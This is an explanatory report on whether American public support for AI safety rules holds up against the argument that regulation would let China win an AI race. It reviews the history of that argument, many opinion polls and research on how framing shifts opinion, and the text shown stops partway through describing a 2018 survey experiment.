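# Will public support for AI safety rules survive the argument that America is in a race with China?

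## The question and the race argument

AI safety rules, often called guardrails, are binding requirements on the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as testing a system before release, meeting independent standards or reporting serious incidents. Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they want such rules. President Donald Trump, senior Republicans in Congress and parts of the technology industry reply that rules would slow American companies and let China take the lead in AI. The question is whether public support will last once people have heard that argument many times, and whether it would survive a recession or a serious AI accident.

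The rules concern a small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems (frontier models). California's Senate Bill 1047, proposed in 2024, would have required these companies to run safety tests on their models before releasing them. It was the first American proposal to do so, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In such a test, examiners might try to get the model to help them make a pathogen or break into a power company's network. If they succeeded, the company would have to fix the problem before release. The governor vetoed the bill. A federal bill of June 2026 combined twice-yearly audits of four big developers with a three-year freeze on state AI development laws, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes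 State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

### Where the argument comes from

The race frame presents AI policy as a contest with a rival country, usually China, in which rules would make America lose its lead. It dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan for China to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, used the frame a year later, when he testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. He warned that if America restricted work on things like facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

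Joe Biden's administration also believed in the race, but it mostly tried to win by holding China back, and it began restricting Chinese access to advanced chips in October 2022. Biden also signed an executive order with AI safeguards, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", said that this proved Trump right. So two presidents who both believed in the race made opposite choices about domestic safeguards.

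Companies have spent heavily to promote the race argument. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". Meta funds the American Edge Project, which ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race in 2025. OpenAI's submission to the White House that year mentioned China more than 30 times. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told the newsletter Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Transformer discloses that its main funder is a foundation that works on catastrophic risks and has backed several groups in this debate.

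The argument came to a head in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Trump answered the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). *Will regulating AI let China get ahead* (Phillips, 2026) quotes Senator Ted Cruz making the same point: "I'd rather they be American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots."

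### The argument step by step

The reasoning has four steps:

1. Advanced AI gives a country military and economic power.
2. China is close behind the United States, or could soon be ahead.
3. Safety rules slow American companies.
4. So rules put the American lead at risk, and losing it would be worse than the harm the rules prevent.

Advocates often leave the second half of step 4 unsaid, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

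Few people on either side deny that AI brings power. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most*, compares the contest with the nuclear arms race and considers falling behind more dangerous this time. He relies on Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who argues that a country that trailed in missiles during the Cold War could build more of them. But better AI helps to build the next generation of AI, so a country that falls behind may never catch up. Anduril sells AI-driven defence systems, so Brose has an interest in this conclusion, but his argument is still a serious one.

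Critics doubt that Beijing is running the same race. China's main AI strategy doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as a person at most mental work), as Transformer points out, and Chinese planners compare AI to electricity. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. However, published plans are limited evidence, and several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI.

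Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months in June 2026 and gave this as a reason to avoid overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that giving up oversight for speed only makes sense if speed produces a lasting lead, and that AI leads disappear within months. In a public ranking where users compare chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although America had about ten times as much computing infrastructure. Leads shrink because researchers change jobs, companies publish models openly, and efficient methods spread.

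Much of the dispute is about whether an AI lead compounds, as Thiessen thinks, or leaks to rivals, as Abiri thinks. Abiri's figures come from before AI agents became crucial to building AI, a change that Rendall and colleagues treat as a possible early stage of self-improvement. That change makes Thiessen's view stronger than it was in early 2025, but it also adds to the safety worry, since a system that improves itself quickly is harder to check. If leads do leak, a Chinese lead would too, which makes losing the race somewhat less frightening.

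The third step deserves more scrutiny than it has had. Cruz warned in 2025 against saddling developers with "European-style regulations", and OpenAI told the White House that state rules could hinder competitiveness and undermine national security. Abiri answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Most research on how regulation affects competitiveness concerns environmental rules, and a review he cites found that their effects were generally small. But carmakers are only loosely comparable to an AI laboratory whose lead is measured in months, so this evidence doesn't settle the matter. China also regulates AI. Its 2023 measures on generative AI kept security assessments and rules on political content, though officials dropped a plan for blanket licensing, which observers attributed to Beijing's wish to support the industry.

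The type of rule also matters. In September 2026, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished but to stop asking for an approval process, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He prefers product liability, which makes a company pay for harm its product has already caused, whereas a testing rule applies before release. A person can accept the race argument against approval and still want companies to pay for the harm they cause.

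Critics make two objections to the last step. One is that many rules make sense whatever China does. In *AI Regulation and the China Question*, Sunstein (2026) points out that nobody says America should have no Clean Air Act until China passes one, because the act protects Americans from harm at home. He grants that a rule could backfire, for instance by delaying AI that defends against cyberattacks, and that an agreement with China would be valuable. A reader, Matt Reardon, replied that the live debate is about rules strong enough to prevent a catastrophe, which directly affect the capabilities the two countries are competing over. Reardon has a point, because Sunstein's argument works well for rules against fraud but less well for a halt to frontier training.

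The other objection is that deregulation itself weakens security. Abiri argues that removing safeguards makes cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier in the near term, later lets models help small groups towards biological weapons, and in the long run leads countries to deploy systems that nobody can control. Rendall and colleagues add the risk of war, since a country that fears a rival's sudden advantage may strike first. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) describes an analysis claiming that American rules would also slow China, because Chinese progress is closely tied to the pace of American progress. That is plausible if China mostly copies the US, but much less so otherwise.

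Some people between the two camps would slow down on certain conditions. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, from the conservative think tank AEI, supports slowing down if China shows restraint in return. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, hopes for a mutual slowdown. Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who suspect that both American camps simply want to contain China.

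Politicians who make the race argument also accept some limits on AI. Trump said "we can put guardrails", House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for "some safety measures", and Cruz is working on a bipartisan bill about biological and nuclear risks. These positions can shift, and two days after his statement Johnson said that AI companies can regulate themselves. Still, voters who hear such statements can believe in the race and also want rules, so the race argument is less effective against public support than against a particular bill.

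### What it would mean for support to survive

"Support" covers several things that can move separately, so a forecast needs a measure for each.

Headline support is the share of people who favour safety rules when the question includes no drawback. Trade-off support is the share who still favour them when the question includes one, such as slower development or falling behind China. Either kind of support survives if it stays above half in polls that use the same wording. Salience is how much the issue matters to people compared with other issues. Pollsters estimate it by asking for the country's most important problems or the issues that decide people's votes. Salience has no natural threshold, so the test is whether AI rises or falls against other issues. The party gap is the difference in support between Democrats and Republicans, in percentage points. Support survives on this measure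 as long as most people in each party favour the rules.

Here is an invented country with two parties of equal size, surveyed twice.

| Measure | First survey | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Headline support | 66% | 66% |
| Trade-off support | 55% | 41% |
| Name AI among their top three issues | 15% | 5% |
| Democrats / Republicans in favour | 72% / 60% | 88% / 44% |
| Party gap | 12 points | 44 points |

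Overall support for AI rules could stay the same even if most Republicans came to oppose them, a majority of the public abandoned them when a poll question mentioned China, and hardly anyone voted on the issue. A Republican senator could then block a testing bill at little political risk. Conversely, support could fall from 80% to 65% while the remaining supporters came to care much more, and the bill might pass.

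### What a poll can and cannot show

Pollsters usually interview a sample of around a thousand people, so results vary by chance. For a random sample of n people of whom a share p say yes, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), or 3 points either way for a thousand people split evenly. The true figure lies within that margin in 19 samples out of 20. A fall from 55% to 52% between two such polls may therefore be due to chance.

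The margin of error is larger for small groups. With 300 Democrats and 300 Republicans in the sample, it is about 8 points for the gap between them and about 11 points for a change in that gap from one poll to the next, so a single pollster could easily miss the start of a partisan split. The formula also assumes random selection, but many online polls recruit volunteers and weight them to resemble the population, which adds errors that the formula doesn't count.

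Question wording adds another kind of error. A forced choice offers two options, such as safety or speed, and people without a view pick one anyway. It also assumes the third step of the race argument, so someone who agrees with Abiri that good rules reduce speed only a little has no option that fits their view. The answers are useful for learning what people would choose if the trade-off were real, but they don't show whether people believe it is.

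Agree/disagree questions have a different fault, because some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement. A pollster could ask half a sample whether they agree that the government should test AI even if that slows companies down, and the other half whether they agree that it should avoid slowing companies down with tests. Both statements might win a majority. Careful pollsters split the sample this way and report both results.

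Who paid for a poll also matters. Companies and safety groups both benefit from favourable results, and a sponsor can get them without faking data by choosing the wording, placing a worrying question just before the important one, or publishing only the results it likes. A sponsored poll can still be sound if the pollster releases the full questionnaire. Comparing repeated polls from the same series, with the same wording, is safer still, because a slant that stays constant has little effect on the measured change.

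## How much support there is before China is mentioned

In most polls that don't mention China, about 60% to 90% of Americans support AI safety rules. The range is wide mainly because pollsters describe the rules differently and offer different alternatives. Telling people that rules would slow AI down makes surprisingly little difference.

### Rules at no cost

Support is highest when the question mentions no drawback to the rules. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September 2026 how important it was for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems. In total, 91% called it important (74% very and 17% somewhat), and 7% called it unimportant. The university ran the poll with its computing and business schools, and the margin of error was 3.5 points.

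That question sets a low bar, because someone who wants labels on fake videos and someone who wants a government licence for every frontier model can both call guardrails important. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, a poll that the polling firm Verasight published in July 2026, asked 1,690 adults about particular rules. It found that 89% wanted companies to publish their safety test results, and 89% wanted independent experts to review the most powerful systems before release. Somewhat fewer, 80%, wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system. That power is close to the approval process that David Sacks told the companies to stop asking for, so even the most disputed kind of rule has wide support when people hear nothing against it.

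Questions about whether there should be more or less regulation give lower figures. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 adult citizens around 1 April, 48% wanted much more regulation of AI and 27% wanted somewhat more. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank, asked about AI and quantum technology in June 2025, and *Americans Favor Greater AI and Quantum Regulation* (Smeltz and El Baz) reports that only a plurality wanted greater regulation. People need some idea of how much regulation already exists to answer such questions, and many may not have one.

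### When safety slows AI down

Quinnipiac also asked whether the government should require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Support was 86%, slightly below the 91% on the other question, and opposition was 9%. Some of the difference may have nothing to do with slowing AI development, since only this question describes a definite requirement.

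In 2025, Gallup ran a nationally representative survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that former Google chief Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology. It asked people to choose between maintaining rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI progressed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing those rules. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. The rules were the choice of 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans.

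This result is more convincing because the sponsor is devoted to American competitiveness and had little reason to want it. But the wording favored the rules. The word "maintain" presents them as the status quo, and the mention of data security attracts people who mostly worry about their personal information.

A Democratic and a Republican polling firm interviewed 1,002 registered voters for Fox News between 15 and 18 May 2026. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 80% wanted regulation to put protecting the public first, while 19% preferred promoting innovation. That 19% is twice the share who chose speed in Gallup's poll. Innovation may sound better than speed, but the Fox News poll also recorded almost nobody as unsure, so most people without a view must have picked one of the two answers. Nearly eight in ten called it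 extremely (40%) or very (37%) urgent for the government to address AI regulation, though they weren't asked which other problems should wait, which makes it easier to call this one urgent.

The prospect of slower AI most likely loses the rules so little support because most people would welcome it. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, from a panel that NORC recruits by random selection. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026) and 27% at about the right pace (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted American companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

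A question that includes "even if it slows down AI development" barely tests whether people would give something up for safety. A question about delayed medicines would be a harder test. In 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked about the effect of AI on 13 areas of life, from jobs to children's safety online. Medical research was the only area where more people expected a good effect (57%) than a bad one (16%) (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If a pollster asked whether people would accept safety rules that delayed a cancer drug by two years, the result might be much closer.

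The closest thing to such a test is a University of Maryland survey (2025) on five proposals for AI rules that were before Congress. Americans were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities of both parties still favoured all five proposals. Steven Kull, who directed the work, concluded that the public is wary of government regulation but even more wary of unconstrained AI.

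The AP-NORC poll also shows why people can want rules without wanting a slowdown. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to say AI is moving too quickly (76% to 54%), but similar shares of both parties say the government should treat keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important. About eight in ten adults overall say this, while only about half say the same about promoting innovation. People rated each aim separately, though, and did not have to give up one to get another.

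### How the alternative changes the answer

*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) found between 59% and 78% support for federal oversight of advanced AI, depending on the question. The institute, a think tank, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 and asked about oversight in eight ways. It used volunteers from online panels and gives a margin of error of 4.2 points. The institute calls its research independent, but it used the results to argue for binding rules, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion. The first five rows below are choices between two approaches, and the last three are single proposals that people could support or oppose.

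| Question | For oversight | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Focus on safety review, or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Standards led by government, or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
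| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Federal national-security testing | 59% | 23% |

In the first row, the alternative put all the responsibility for illegal activity on users, which few people want. As the alternative gets milder, its share grows from 8% to 24%. The items differ in policy as well as wording, so wording doesn't explain the whole 19-point range. The institute also paired most options with the strongest objection to them. For some items that objection may have been foreign competition, in which case the race argument had already reduced the lower figures slightly.

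Support for a ban depends on the alternative. The institute asked two questions about the same local ban on data centres, the large buildings that house AI computers. When the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was data centres whose AI systems had to meet safety standards, 38% did. A temporary ban on more powerful AI beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, but lost to mandatory standards by 66% to 21%. Many people who choose a ban seem to want some protection and accept whatever kind is offered, so high support for a ban or a pause is weak evidence of how many people would insist on one.

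The choice in Washington is rarely between rules and nothing. On 29 September 2026, just after Quinnipiac finished its interviews, Trump announced that AI companies would police themselves. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) describes the terms, which include safety assessments by third parties and stricter internal controls, all voluntary. Some of the public might accept that instead of government rules. In the Gallup survey, 97% said that AI safety should be subject to rules, but 53% wanted companies to write shared rules together and 54% wanted the government to write them. People could evidently choose both. Independent experts were the most popular choice to test AI systems before release, at 72%, compared with 48% for the government.

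Other answers suggest that a voluntary deal would satisfy only a minority. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, respondents preferred required review to voluntary review by almost three to one, and in the Quinnipiac poll 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But in a Fox News poll of registered voters, 63% lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that has hardly changed since 2023. Opponents of rules might therefore persuade more people by attacking the regulator than by defending the companies.

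### Whether support is rising

Support for AI rules is older than the current alarm. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, list several early American polls. In one from November 2022, the month when OpenAI released ChatGPT, 82% favoured government regulation of AI. In January 2023 Monmouth University asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 55% were in favour and 41% against. A few months later the research group Rethink Priorities asked a similar question and found 70% in favour and 21% against. The 15-point gap between those two polls is a reason not to read a trend into polls by different firms. Monmouth's 55% and the 68% who chose drug-style review in June 2026, for instance, are not good evidence that support rose by 13 points.

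Repeated questions are a better guide, but most are about AI itself and only a few are about rules. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who say AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. In Quinnipiac's polling, the share who say this about their day-to-day lives rose 11 points in the year to March 2026, to 55%, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). By September it was 53%. Views of AI worsened between 2025 and early 2026, then levelled off despite a run of AI security breaches in the summer.

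Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people twice, in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, which could be chance, so views on regulation seem to have stayed about the same. Over the same period, opposition to a new data centre nearby rose from 49% to 61%, too much to be chance.

Individual answers changed much more than the totals. The share of people expecting AI to harm the country hardly moved between the two rounds, but the correlation between people's first and second answers about AI's effect was only 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Many people had moved in opposite directions or answered a little carelessly, and the changes cancelled out.

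Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro's 1992 book *The Rational Public* examined more than a thousand policy questions that American pollsters had repeated in identical words between 1935 and 1990. On more than half of them, opinion did not change significantly, which with ordinary samples meant a shift of less than about six points. Where opinion did change, almost half of the shifts were smaller than ten points. Pollsters tend to repeat a question when they expect movement, so these questions probably overstate how much opinion moves.

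On that record, a collapse in support for AI rules would be very unusual. The 86% support that Quinnipiac found would have to fall by more than 36 points to drop below half. The 59% that the AI Policy Institute found for national-security testing would have to fall by only ten, and shifts of that size are common enough. So the forecast depends a good deal on which rule Congress is debating, because a bill like the less popular proposals could lose majority support after a much smaller shift.

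There are two reasons to trust this base rate less for AI than for an issue like taxes. Page and Shapiro found that opinion changed more abruptly on foreign policy than on domestic matters, usually after wars and other major events, and the race argument makes AI a foreign policy issue. AI is also a new issue, and the 12-point jump on data centres took about four months. So far the quick shifts have mostly gone against the industry, but the next one may not.

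Support would also erode slowly if younger people cared less about safety, but the polls are mixed on whether they do. In the Fox News poll, 66% of voters under 30 put protecting the public first, against 88% of those aged 65 and over. But in the AP-NORC poll of all adults, people under 30 were more worried about the pace of AI than people over 60, and Gallup found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who see more harm than good in AI rose from 36% to 47% in a year. Samples of young people are small, and young registered voters may differ from the rest of their generation, so there is no good evidence that any generation would drop the rules.

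### Whether the pattern is only American

In December 2025, the Swedish political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment on AI regulation with 14,239 people in seven countries. Each person saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose between the two in each pair. A proposal could aim at people's safety or at technological innovation, could come from governments or technology firms, and could apply nationally or internationally. Because these features varied at random, the researchers could infer from the choices how much each one mattered, without asking people directly what they value.

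Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found that aiming at safety made a proposal 12 percentage points more likely to win. People chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. This gap is much smaller than Gallup's 80% to 9%, though both proposals in each pair were regulations, so nobody had to choose between rules and speed, and the other features competed for attention. Even so, appearing first in the pair gave a proposal an advantage of almost the same size. The researchers balanced the order, so this doesn't bias the result, but it suggests that many people held their preference for safety rather loosely. About four in ten also failed a check on whether they were reading the questions, and the preference was only slightly stronger among those who passed.

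The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. People in China also leaned towards safety, but by too little to rule out chance. In all seven countries, well-educated, well-paid professionals leaned towards safety about 8 points less than other people did. The people most likely to write the rules may therefore be more open to the case for innovation than the public is.

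AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports an earlier survey of 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States, conducted in April 2025. People in all six countries rejected the idea that technology companies should be free to develop AI without government restrictions. They also wanted regulation to cover only high-risk systems, which fits rules for frontier models better than rules for all products that use AI.

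In China, support for regulation goes together with optimism about AI. Lundgren and Tallberg measured agreement that AI requires regulation on a seven-point scale in seven countries. Their Chinese sample had the highest average, 5.59, against 5.40 for the United States. In April 2024, Corvino and Li found that 85% of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two most prestigious universities, agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI, and 80% expected AI to do more good than harm.

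The students are not typical of people in China. They had to supply their WeChat account names to receive payment, which may have discouraged answers that the government would dislike. Even if the 85% is accurate, regulation may mean something different to them, since Chinese rules already include political control of content. Although most of them supported regulation, more opposed a six-month worldwide pause on large AI systems (43%) than supported one (35%). Americans had favoured a similar pause by about two to one or more in polls the year before.

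## What happens to support when the question mentions China

When pollsters set AI safety rules against the race with China, more people still choose the rules. Mentioning China lowers support for the rules by between nothing and 16 points, depending on how the pollster brings it up. In the survey with the biggest drop, 50% of voters still wanted limits on AI at the end, and 33% wanted the fastest possible development. But most of these questions describe the loss of the American lead as a possibility, and people who thought it certain could well answer differently.

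### How a frame changes an answer

A framing effect is a change in people's answers about the same policy when a question or speaker stresses one consideration over another. *Framing Theory* (Chong and Druckman, 2007) gives the example of a poll on whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a rally. 85% said yes when the question began with the importance of free speech, and 45% said yes when it began with the risk of violence. Most people care about both, and the opening words affect how much weight they give each.

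Chong and Druckman describe an attitude as a weighted sum. For an AI safety rule and two considerations, it looks like this:

attitude = (weight on safety × score for safety) + (weight on the lead × score for the lead)

The scores record how much good or harm a person thinks the rule does on each count. The weights record how much each count matters to them at that moment, and they add up to 1. If the weighted total of the scores is above zero, the person favours the rule.

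Suppose a voter scores a testing rule at +4 for safety, on a scale from −10 to +10, and at −3 for the American lead. She gives safety 70% of the weight and the lead 30%, so her total is (0.7 × 4) + (0.3 × −3) = 1.9, and she favours the rule. Then she sees an advertisement about China and begins to weight the two equally. Her total falls to (0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × −3) = 0.5. She still favours the rule, though less firmly, and would oppose it only if the lead took more than four-sevenths of the weight.

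Her neighbour scores the rule at only +2 for safety but otherwise agrees with her. His total starts at 0.5, and the same advertisement lowers it to −0.5, so he switches sides. A yes-or-no poll would record his change but not hers, although the advertisement moved both of them.

Someone who thinks, like Gilad Abiri, that good rules barely slow companies down would score the rule in this example at about zero for its effect on America's lead, so emphasizing China could not turn that person against it. An opponent of the rule would have to change the score by convincing them that rules do hurt the lead. Political scientists usually call this persuasion, and they call changing the weights framing. Politicians who make the race argument are trying to do both.

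### Competing frames and repeated frames

Real voters hear more than one side of a debate. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Chong and Druckman ran experiments on two local controversies, a plan to limit urban growth and a rally by an extremist group. They varied which arguments each participant read, how convincing the arguments were and how often they appeared. The quality of an argument mattered more than how often people read it. Competition between the two sides changed the arguments' effects but did not remove them, and a weak argument could backfire when people read it next to a strong one.

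The race argument has some features of a strong frame. Gallup found in 2025 that 85% of Americans think a global competition for the most advanced AI is already under way, so advocates don't have to convince people that there is a race. But its messengers are a weakness. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, as Fortune reported, and most Americans distrust the heads of AI companies. The opposing frame, that people could lose control of AI, is also strong. The two frames therefore probably largely offset each other, and a survey that presents only one will overstate its effect on a public that hears both.

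Chong and Druckman found in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) that people who read both sides at once tended to end up in the middle. People who read them at different times usually gave more weight to the later message, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. This didn't happen to people who formed a considered opinion on the first message and kept it. But Alexander Coppock and colleagues found in 2018 that newspaper opinion articles shifted readers' views and that much of the shift remained a month later.

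Politicians have repeated the race argument since 2018. Repetition does more to renew the argument's fading effect than to increase it, so support for AI safety rules should dip when the argument dominates the news and recover when the subject changes. Many people also hold their views on AI loosely, as the shifting answers in the Annenberg panel showed, so they are more likely to follow the latest message.

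People who have already heard the race argument many times should change their answers little when a survey repeats it, and their answers to questions that don't mention China already include its effect. Researchers call this pretreatment. If it is widespread, the high support in ordinary polls has already survived the argument. But for years, according to Transformer, advocates aimed the argument mostly at Washington. Many voters may have first heard it in the advertisements of 2025 or in Trump's statements of September 2026, and its effect on them may be still to come.

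### Polls that make people choose

Naming China made no visible difference between two Fox News polls. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 of the 1,001 registered voters interviewed in December 2025 favoured a careful approach to AI to manage its potential risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. In the May 2026 poll, where the alternative was promoting innovation rather than staying ahead of China, 80% chose protecting the public and 19% chose innovation. The comparison is rough, because the polls were five months apart and few people oppose being "careful", but a strong China effect would probably have shown up.

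Naming China may have changed which age groups favoured speed, though. In May 2026, voters aged 65 and over were much more likely than voters under 30 to put protecting the public first. In December 2025, when the question mentioned China, the older group leaned more towards forging ahead and the younger group more towards caution.

A question about China may sway more older voters because they tend to be both more worried about AI and more concerned that America should lead in it. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, against 41% of those under 35. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 56% of people aged 65 and over think it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, compared with 26% of those aged 18 to 29. Older people also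 vote at higher rates than young people, so a politician could lose more from this shift than the overall figures suggest.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, by Swartz, describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research, a polling firm that works mostly for Democratic and progressive clients. The survey put the trade-off more bluntly, and most respondents preferred stricter rules even if these might cost the United States its lead over China. Swartz gives no percentages, so the size of the majority is unclear.

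In Change Research's March 2025 survey, *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, 62% of respondents wanted strict rules to make AI safe and fair even if these slowed innovation, and 20% wanted fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness even if that increased the risk. DeepSeek had released R1 two months earlier, so if a visible Chinese success could turn the public against rules, this would have been a likely time to see it.

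Republican support for stricter AI rules may have slipped from a majority to a plurality between March 2025 and April 2026. In March 2025, majorities in every party group preferred stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive. For April 2026, Swartz says only that more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. The difference could also reflect the wording, since the later question named China and a lost lead, while the earlier one mentioned competitiveness in general. A pollster could find out whether support fell by asking the same question twice.

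The AI Policy Institute asked the question in its strongest form in a June 2024 survey of 1,040 Americans, published by TIME. It asked whether the US should use its lead in AI to impose strict limits and tough tests everywhere, so that nobody could build a powerful AI system, or to build at top speed, outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. Respondents chose the first option by 50% to 23%, although many officials in Washington had been persuaded by the idea of a decisive advantage, meaning that whoever gets there first will dominate for good.

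In another question from the same poll, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. That result is weaker than it looks, because the question described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Voters who cared only about national security could choose it. People were choosing between two ways to keep the country safe, and the institute, which campaigns for caution, had made its own sound more protective.

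### Polls that favour the race argument

The best evidence for the race argument comes from America's New Majority Project (2024), a project of Newt Gingrich, the former Republican Speaker of the House. The Republican polling firm McLaughlin & Associates and Gingrich's company surveyed 2,000 registered voters online from 11 to 14 May 2024. They asked whether people preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that limited its development. At first, 66% chose limits and 19% chose speed.

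The pollsters then asked about China, and 43% said the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development at home. When the pollsters repeated the original question, support for speed had risen from 19% to 33%, and support for limits had fallen from 66% to 50%. The lead for limits had shrunk from 47 points to 17.

This is a large effect, and it shows that much of the support for limits was soft. America's New Majority Project concluded that the threat of Chinese leadership can weaken support for restrictions, but that rapid development remains a minority position. The sponsor would have liked a stronger result, so its acceptance that limits had more support is easier to trust.

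The size of the shift is less certain. The survey had no comparison group that answered the question twice without hearing about China, so some people may have changed their answers because being asked again made them think they should reconsider. Participants also heard about the threat from China without a matching reminder of the dangers of AI, and they answered immediately, before the effect could fade. On the other hand, a few survey questions expose people to the argument much less than a president and an advertising campaign making it for months. The survey is also from May 2024, before Americans grew more negative about AI.

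If other rules also lost about a quarter of their supporters to the race argument, support for letting the government block a risky system would fall from 80% in Verasight's poll to about 61%. Support for national-security testing would fall from 59% in the AI Policy Institute's poll to about 45%. This is only a rough guide, partly because some of the institute's questions may already have included the race argument. But it shows that a shift of this size would leave popular rules with majority support but not less popular ones.

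In another poll, reported in Axios' *Americans see AI as competitive advantage* (2024), three in five adults said AI would help America compete with other countries, and a majority agreed that it could strengthen national security. Somebody who believes this has a reason to worry about rules that slow AI down, but 62% in the same poll favoured companies and government working together on responsible AI development.

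Fear of AI doesn't always weaken the race argument. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about military uses of AI. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive of using it in war, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that some people see these risks as a strategic reason to have the technology. The strongest predictor of support was believing that AI is beneficial, followed by a readiness to use military force in foreign policy.

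The same logic could apply to frontier models. A voter who hears that AI might help to build biological weapons may conclude that companies need strict testing, or that America must build such models before China does. Advocates of rules usually assume that public alarm helps their cause. Jungherr and colleagues found a correlation, and it concerns weapons rather than safety rules, but it is a reason to doubt that assumption.

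### The experiment on an arms race

Randomly assigning what respondents read can separate the effect of the China argument from everything else in a survey, because the groups then differ only by chance and in what they read. Forced choices and repeated questions can't do this. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports such an experiment, run for the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University, in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults.

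Every participant first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. One group read nothing more. The others each read one of three short news articles:

- **Nationalist:** the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quote from a senior official at the National Security Council.
- **Risks of an arms race:** the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quote from Elon Musk.
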